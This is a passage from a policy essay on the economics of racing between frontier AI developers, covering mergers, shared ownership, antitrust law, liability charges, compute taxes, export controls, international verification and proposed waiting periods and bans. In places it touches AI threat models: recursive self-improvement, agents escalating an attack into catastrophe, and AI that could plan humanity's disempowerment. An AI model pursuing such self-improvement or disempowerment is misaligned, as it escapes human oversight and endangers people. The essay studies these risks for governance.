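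A different model by one of the Chicago paper's own authors points the other way. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer ends up with a product and that the danger depends only on the least careful one. Loosening safety a little then raises a developer's chance of winning by an amount proportional to

(*n* − 1) / *n*²,

which is 0.25 with two developers and 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. Two competitors are the worst case in this model, at least if they value winning less than they fear the disaster.

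Merging five developers into two would therefore reduce the risk in the first two models but could increase it in Polborn's. In all three, one developer is safer than two. In Polborn's model, it also matters who merges, because the most reckless developer alone determines how careful the others can be and still compete. Buying out that developer would reduce the risk more than merging two cautious ones.

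### Merging companies or their research

A full merger would remove the incentive to race, because a joint owner gains nothing when one of its laboratories beats another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates that three laboratories run for their combined profit would take 69 months over the dangerous period, instead of 18 when racing, and the risk would fall from 75% to 6%. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as joint owners would require. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, joint control lowers it to about 4%.

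A merger binds the parties firmly, because one board controls the money, the chips and the release dates. But the merged company still has reason to race against anyone outside it, and a merger among followers can make the race closer and more dangerous. Suppose three developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model have capabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with enmity at 1. The leader's safety level equals its lead, which is 0.2. If the first two merge, their lead over the third, and so their safety level, is at least 0.4. If the second and third merge instead and their capabilities add up to 0.4, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1.

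Staff can also leave and start a competitor, as OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic. Even a single owner has no financial reason to account for harm to outsiders, so a merger would not remove the need for liability.

A joint project would pool only the most advanced research and let the companies sell their own products, which would keep some competition for customers. Contributions that are hard to take back, such as chips and researchers, would tie the companies to the project. Each would still be tempted to withhold its best ideas and run a secret project, since a private head start would improve its chance of dominating the market.

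In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that all publish their capabilities research immediately slow to the same pace as under joint control, without any shared organization, because none can get ahead. Actual publication falls well short of this because companies publish late and keep some findings private. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### A promise to stop and help the leader

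OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

Such a promise could benefit both sides. In the earlier race between developers with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the follower expects to win nothing. If the follower stops, the leader can take full precautions. The leader could then give the follower 10% of the prize and still raise its own expected payoff from 20% of the prize to 90%.

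Once the leader has slowed down, the follower could resume work, choose a safety level just below 0.8 and win. That would give it almost an 80% chance of the whole prize, instead of a guaranteed 10% of it. The follower's promise to stop is therefore much more believable if it hands over its chips and staff, because it can't quickly restart without them. The leader would also have to guarantee the follower's payment, or the follower would have no reason to give up its chips and staff.

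OpenAI's promise has neither safeguard. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the charter gives no measurable test of which projects qualify or when they are close to AGI. OpenAI's principles from April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, according to Euronews (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that, after the company's restructuring, its board includes investors who receive a share of its profits. They would lose money if OpenAI stopped competing without compensation.

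A developer could also make a smaller commitment, such as slowing down and spending more on safety without leaving the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if such a commitment is credible, competitors can respond by slowing down too, which may leave everyone better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a weaker effect. If one of three laboratories nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of compute they spend on theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three were bound by the same restraint. A smaller step can make rivals speed up if the prize for leadership is small compared with what every survivor would earn anyway.

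### Owning shares in a rival

Developers could stay separate but own part of one another. If each owns 20% of the other, the loser gets a fifth of the prize. This lowers enmity from 1 to 0.8 and the average disaster risk in the standard two-developer example from 80% to 75%. Stakes of 50% would lower the risk to 60%.

Shared ownership has two advantages over a windfall clause. The loser receives money directly, so how much it values donations to others doesn't matter. The shares also change hands before anyone has won, so the winner doesn't have to decide to pay. The winner could still try to dilute the loser's stake by issuing new shares, or keep its profits inside the company.

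Pooling the prize completely might achieve most of the risk reduction of a merger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the risk is 75% when three laboratories race for the prize, 12% when they remain separate but speed has no effect on who wins it, and 6% under joint control. Pooling helps less when racing is less dangerous to begin with. It lowers a starting risk of 25% to about 10%, compared with 4% under joint control.

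A developer with only a small stake in a rival still has most of the temptation to compete unsafely. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and continues to compete with it. A developer that expected to win could also sell its shares in the rival beforehand, unless the agreement required it to keep them.

Outside investors who own shares in both companies could have a similar influence. An investor with equal stakes in two developers doesn't care which of them wins. If such investors owned 40% of each company and managers gave their interests that much weight, enmity would fall to 0.6 and the risk to about 67%. But managers may give those interests less weight, because their own pay and reputation depend on their own company, and a founder with special voting rights can ignore other shareholders. Investors who own both can also sell their shares in the more cautious company if it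 falls behind.

### A cautious public competitor

Governments could enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris notes that Switzerland is developing a similar model.

Adding a perfectly safe public project that is as fast as any one firm to the earlier example with five well-funded firms lowers the overall risk from 28% to about 23%. Almost all of this reduction comes from the project's one-in-six chance of winning, since the private firms are about as careful as before. With two private firms, the overall risk falls from 21% to 15%, but those firms become slightly less careful. A public project that nobody expects to win would therefore do little to reduce the risk.

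A publicly funded joint project would need a much larger budget than its private rivals to be both fast and safe. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts the cost of a frontier project shared by allied countries at about $500 billion. Politicians who had spent that much might also want to win, and could start treating caution as an obstacle. A fixed safety rule and an independent board would make this harder, but a later government could change both.

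### Whether competition law allows cooperation

A merger of leading developers would have to pass review by competition authorities. Looser arrangements are subject to the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

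Joint safety tests, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 evaluations of each other's public models, are relatively easy to defend under antitrust law. An agreement to pause is harder to defend because the companies would be agreeing to produce less. Felstead thinks even OpenAI's promise to assist a rival could break the law once it took effect. A company may decide on its own to stop competing, but helping a rival would require an agreement with that rival.

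Customers have already sued over an alleged slowdown agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers filed the case in September, days after Anthropic's Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may choose to slow down on its own, and object only to the companies doing it together.

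Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society said protected public safety. One competition-law expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may stop courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Another warns that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that kept competitors out. Most of the experts surveyed oppose a special exemption for AI but want clearer government guidance.

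Developers already have some lawful ways to cooperate, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these leave more room than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. They can also form a research venture under a law that guarantees courts will judge it by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that. But this law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary pauses after specific warning signs, and exempting the exchange of safety information from antitrust law, as Congress did for information about cybersecurity threats in 2015.

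AI companies have asked for much more, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep new competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

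The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies' profits as well as the public. But the models suggest that a pause binding every developer would reduce risk far more than shared tests or voluntary restraint by one company. Congress could avoid much of the legal problem by ordering the pause, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

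### What concentration would cost

The most predictable drawback is higher prices. Suppose a chatbot costs $10 a month to run and customers would pay up to $30. Two similar developers would have reason to undercut each other until the price was not far above $10, while a single owner of both could charge close to $30. Some people would then stop using AI that would have benefited them. A company with no competitors could also refuse customers it disliked.

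A single developer might also put less effort into everyday safety. It could still charge more for a reliable model, but fewer customers would leave because of its faults, since they would have no rival to switch to. A merger could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe while increasing the number of smaller accidents.

The political power of a dominant AI company is harder to price. Trout cites a warning that a company with a decisive lead in AI could turn its economic dominance into political control. Long before that, a government that relied on one company for its defence and public services would struggle to fine it or suspend its models. Legislators would also lose the experts at rival companies who can now tell them when a developer's claims are wrong. The government could in principle break the company up later, but that would restart the race between developers.

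A single developer would also be a single point of failure. Merging the five developers in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse would reduce the chance of mistaking an unsafe system for a safe one from 23% to 5%. But fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice a mistake, and hospitals, banks and power companies might all be using the same faulty model.

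## Rival states and developers that money does not deter

Market mechanisms can make a race safer only if three things are true:

1. Everyone in the race responds to money.
2. The charge applies to everyone in the race.
3. The charge takes effect before a disaster happens.

A charge here means anything that makes carelessness more expensive, such as a tax, a permit, an insurance premium or the prospect of damages. If all three conditions hold, a large enough charge will make every racer take more care. A secret military project in another country could meet none of them. It doesn't need to make a profit, foreign tax collectors can't reach it, and outsiders may learn of its mistakes only after the harm is done.

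### Developers that want more than money

Suppose the founder of a company worth $500 billion would happily run it without a profit. The founder believes that an AI disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, and that a release by the company has a 10% chance of causing one, compared with 20% for a release by its main rival. The founder also expects the rival to go ahead if the company holds back. By these estimates, holding back would raise the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, an expected loss of $10 trillion, which is 20 times the most the company could pay in charges.

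A charge stops a developer like this only if

charge > expected profit + value of influence + (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety) × harm from a disaster.

The value of influence is what the developer would pay to shape humanity's future itself rather than leave that to a rival. If this value plus the developer's expected profit exceeds everything it owns, no charge it can afford will stop it. A developer that cares only about profit is easier to deter. If it expects to make $170 billion, any charge above that is enough.

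The last term, which the finance researcher David Tan calls the "saviour premium," comes from his paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The premium grows with the size of the feared disaster, so the people who worry most about AI can have the strongest reason to race. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, but both feel this pressure.

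Tan suggests making developers deposit money before a release and forfeit it if they go ahead without an independent safety certificate. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of two rivals $5 trillion. Under the paper's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the system fails, so the deposit would have to be $10 trillion to make the developer wait until the expected gain covers the risk to both rivals. If the developer lost the deposit for any uncertified release, as the paper's text proposes, $1 trillion would be enough. A company worth $500 billion could not pay either amount. Tan accepts that a developer might also give up a smaller deposit as a reasonable price for "total strategic dominance."

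AI executives have given reasons similar to the founder's. Tan cites Sam Altman's argument that AGI built by a US-led democratic group is the only protection against an authoritarian version, and Elon Musk's decision to start xAI because he distrusted his competitors' systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." But he denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, and says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Such statements are weak evidence of a company's motives, because a company that wanted only profit would also gain by presenting itself as the world's protector.

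Even a founder who doesn't care about money needs it to buy chips and pay staff. If a tax or the threat of damages makes the company a bad investment, investors can refuse to fund the next model. The charge then only has to exceed what investors expect to earn, which is far less than $10 trillion. This won't work on a developer that already has enough cash or is funded by its government.

The founder's reasoning also depends on the rival going ahead. If the rival wants profit and the same charge would stop it, the founder has no worse release to prevent, and the $10 trillion no longer counts in the calculation. A charge on both companies can therefore deter a founder whom a charge on the founder's company alone would never deter.

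Staff can put pressure on developers too. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to superintelligence in order to have this influence, which pushes others to race.

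### When the charge covers only one side

Any charge can cause leakage, the movement of an activity to places or firms the charge doesn't cover. For instance, Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on data centers could send computing abroad. Leakage can also change who wins a race.

Of the two developers with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and enmity 1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2 if there is no charge. Suppose the leader's country charges it half the value of the prize if it causes a disaster, while the follower, in another country, owes nothing. The leader would lose money on average at any safety level below about 0.33, so it won't go lower. The follower can then win with a safety level just below 0.13. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the charge and who pays it.

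| Bill after a disaster | Who owes it | Who wins | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Leader | 0.20 |
| Half the prize | Leader only | Follower | 0.13 |
| The whole prize | Leader only | Follower | 0.30 |
| Half the prize | Both | Leader | 0.53 |
| The whole prize | Both | Leader | 0.70 |

Charging only the leader a moderate amount makes the race more dangerous than charging no one. Charging the leader more makes the race a little safer, but the developer that owes nothing then wins, which few governments would accept. Charging both developers raises safety much more, and the more capable one still wins.

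The United States has only a small lead over China to lose. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that put the best Chinese models 6% behind the best American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% by October. A percentage gap on tests doesn't translate directly into time, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

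The rival might also slow down if the leader did. In the three-laboratory model from the discussion of mergers, when one laboratory nearly stopped capability research, the other two did less of it. That is encouraging if China is racing mainly because the United States is, but less so if it wants advanced AI for its own reasons.

Models with downloadable weights cause a different kind of leakage. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying its developer. Suppose an American chatbot costs $10 a month and running a downloaded model of similar quality costs $11. A 20% tax on paid use raises the chatbot's price to $12, so some customers switch to the downloaded model, whose safeguards they can remove. A government could still tax the downloaded model's training if it took place in the country, or let victims sue a developer with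 assets there. If the developer is abroad and gives the model away, there may be no payment to tax and nobody to sue.

### Charging foreign models and limiting chips

A government can charge foreign developers when they sell to its residents. The European Union does something similar with steel, charging importers for the carbon that foreign mills emit. For AI, the charge could depend on how safely a developer trained its model, wherever the training took place. Regulators can't inspect a foreign laboratory without permission, but they could apply the highest rate to any developer that refused inspection.

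Such a charge cannot make a developer spend more on safety than the profit it earns in that market. Suppose a Chinese developer makes $150 million a year from American customers and the precautions would cost it $200 million. It would lose less by leaving the American market, however high the charge. If it made $1 billion there, it would take the precautions. The charge would not affect developers with no American customers, including any military project.

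Limits on chip exports affect even developers that sell nothing abroad. They are direct rules, but they affect the targeted country much like a higher price for compute. In the race model with enmity 1, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lets the leader raise its safety level by 0.1. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes keeping the American limits while seeking a safety agreement with China. Mowshowitz reports that the follow-up essay calls for three bills on the subject.

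Export limits can also increase enmity. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5, so a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4. If the limits widen the lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls slightly, to 0.375.

The record so far doesn't show whether the limits work. Chinese developers have caught up despite having fewer advanced chips, partly by using them more efficiently, but they might have caught up sooner with more. The United States could also use chips as a reward, selling them to countries that adopt the same safety charges. That would extend the charges to more developers but give up some of the American lead.

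### Charges that states agree on

Governments acting alone are likely to set charges too low, because much of the harm would fall on other countries. In the earlier example, a release has an expected harm of $50 billion, which a $20 billion precaution would remove. If a government counted only the harm to its own citizens, and expected that to be 30% of the total, it would set the tax at $15 billion. The developer would then pay the tax rather than spend $20 billion on the precaution. Governments may set charges even lower to attract AI companies from other countries.

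An agreement could set a common rate, but governments could easily cheat. A state could collect $50 billion from its leading developer and return the money as a research subsidy. If the state owned the developer, it would be paying itself. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine the whole relationship between each government and its AI industry. An agreed cap on compute, with permits that companies can trade across borders, would be easier to check because a subsidy can't create more permits.

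Whether rival states would accept any such limit depends partly on how they see the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that can each pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe.

| Outcome | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing |
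| Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Both race | Both fear the other's victory more than a catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

If each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, they are in a stag hunt, so assurance would help more than a high charge. If only the follower wants to race, the leader could offer it a share of the benefits. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause stable at a lower level of fear. But the gap between American and Chinese models is shrinking, which suggests a joint pause is becoming harder to sustain, since nearly equal states have the most reason to race.

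This model differs from Tan's, in which the size of a shared disaster makes no difference to the decision to release, because Tan's rivals are already in the final stage of a race. Each expects that if it waits, the other will release, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that both pause avoid the danger. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore support an agreement if states reach it early and each can see that the other is keeping it.

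Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, and cite open letters and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Polls and letters are only indirect evidence of what American or Chinese leaders would agree to.

#### What verification would require

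Each state would need to know where the other keeps its large chip clusters and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. It would also need inspectors inside the other's laboratories to check unreleased models. Inspecting often enough may be the hardest requirement. If a secret training run takes four months and inspectors come once a year on a random date, they have a one-in-three chance of arriving during the run. They would have to come at least every four months to be sure of doing so, and more often as better algorithms shortened the runs.

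Good verification can calm the early part of a race but make the end more dangerous. Tan points out that a state which knows its rival is years from success can afford to be careful. If it learns instead that the rival is about to succeed, it may release an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. Tan would combine verification with a promise to share the prize. The follower's share would have to be at least

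expected harm / (cost of development + 2 × expected harm),

where the expected harm is the harm to one of the two states. If development costs $100 billion and each state faces a 10% chance of losing $5 trillion, that is about 45%. When the danger is large, each state must get almost half, whoever wins. No court could force a state that had just built superintelligence to hand over that much.

Cooperation between the two governments is at a much earlier stage. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can reduce confusion after an accident, but each side learns only what the other chooses to report.

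### Charges that come too late

California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a case of this kind. Merck and its insurers took about seven years to settle their dispute over NotPetya. A slow court can still influence a developer that plans ahead. If a company values future money 10% less for each year of delay, a $10 billion award seven years from now is worth about $5 billion to it today. But a founder who expects superintelligence within three years, and thinks it will change everything, may ignore the award.

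Audits and insurance work faster, but they may not keep up either. The FRONTIER Act would require a safety assessment every six months, and insurers commonly set premiums for a year at a time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November the nonprofit evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double the pace, six months between assessments would cover what used to be a year of progress, and inspectors would have to come every three months to examine the same amount of change. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as very slow.

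A developer can also use a new model to build the next one before selling it. Taxes on sales, product liability and safety labels have no effect at that stage. If the model helps its developer build a much more capable successor, the most important decisions may come before the model has any customers. This feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, is called recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times reports that Amodei thinks models can't yet build their successors without people but may be able to soon.

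Some charges do apply early enough. A developer must buy training permits before it uses the compute, and it must pay a deposit before release or, if the law says so, before internal use. A compute tax also covers work that never leads to a product. However, a legislature that revises the rate or the cap only once a year could fall behind. These charges also treat all compute alike unless the law sets a higher rate for AI that does AI research, and developers could avoid the higher rate by relabeling that work.

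### Waiting periods, blocked training and bans

Direct limits don't require anyone to put a price on the danger. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress because of AI's growing role in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a more capable group of agents could turn such an attack into a catastrophe. The follow-up essay of November 30 outlines a law that would make developers wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. The Straits Times reports that the recommended wait is 60 to 90 days. Parekh adds that government or licensed testers could block both the release and the internal training of a model.

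Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, during which its staff can use a new model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. Competition probably explains much of the difference between 14 days and 90. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. A developer that waits 90 days makes as much progress in that time as a rival using its own new model makes in 45, so it falls 45 days behind. With a 14-day wait, it falls a week behind. The real loss would be smaller, because the developer can keep using its older models.

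A legal waiting period would bind every American laboratory, so none would fall behind another, but they could still lose ground to China. With two 90-day waits a year, they would lose up to three months, a quarter to half of the American lead by Amodei's estimate.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill from December that would create a similar delay, starting in April 2027. During the delay, a developer could test a new model and sell it to customers, but couldn't use it to automate its own frontier research. The bill would also limit the percentage of their compute that the largest developers could use for such research. This is looser than a cap on the total amount, since a developer that doubled its compute could double its research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of the organizations behind it.

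The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it in September (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

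The table compares these limits with a charge on compute.

| Measure | Effect on a developer that money doesn't deter | Reach beyond the country | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax or permits | Reduces what it can afford to train | Only through agreements or border charges | Before or during training |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Delays its use of a new model | None without an agreement | Before the model helps build the next one |
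| Power to block training | Stops the model | None without an agreement | When tests reveal a danger |
| Ban on superintelligence | Dissolves the company and imprisons people for up to 20 years | Only through agreements and export controls | Before anyone builds the system |

The threat of prison, like a financial charge, might not deter a founder who expects to save the world. But the founder can't train a frontier model alone. Engineers, cloud companies and chip suppliers would have to risk punishment too, and most of them probably don't share the founder's sense of mission. The clearest advantage of direct limits over financial charges is that a regulator can shut down a data center without changing anybody's mind.

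Limits also require difficult judgments. To enforce a waiting period, someone must decide when a model is much more capable than earlier ones and whether research counts as improving the next one. Evaluators inside the company could check this, though perhaps not for every experiment. The power to block training can fail if the tests miss the danger or the regulator hesitates. The ban depends most on its definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would forbid. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, so developers might not know in advance which models were legal.

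Direct limits, like charges, apply only within a country's borders. An American ban would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and a long enough pause could eliminate the American lead. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence everywhere. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might continue, but he and Mowshowitz agree that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The case against acting alone is therefore weaker for a short delay than for an indefinite ban.

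Governments can combine prices with limits. Suppose every developer must wait 60 days before using a model, and must also leave a deposit that it forfeits if evaluators find that it used the model early. The wait slows even a developer that would pay to skip it, and the deposit gives ordinary companies a reason to watch their staff. A limit on training could likewise be combined with liability, which would give developers a reason to do more than the minimum.

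Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies need regulation "in addition to existing product liability rules," and that obeying the regulation should not shield them from lawsuits. But Amodei would keep the negligence standard rather than adopt strict liability.

Financial incentives can also help states agree on a limit. A country that is behind gives up its chance of winning when it accepts a pause, but a share of the leader's profits or cheaper access to its models could make the pause worthwhile. If a government cares more about power than money, the leader may have to offer it something else, such as a role in deciding how both countries use advanced AI.
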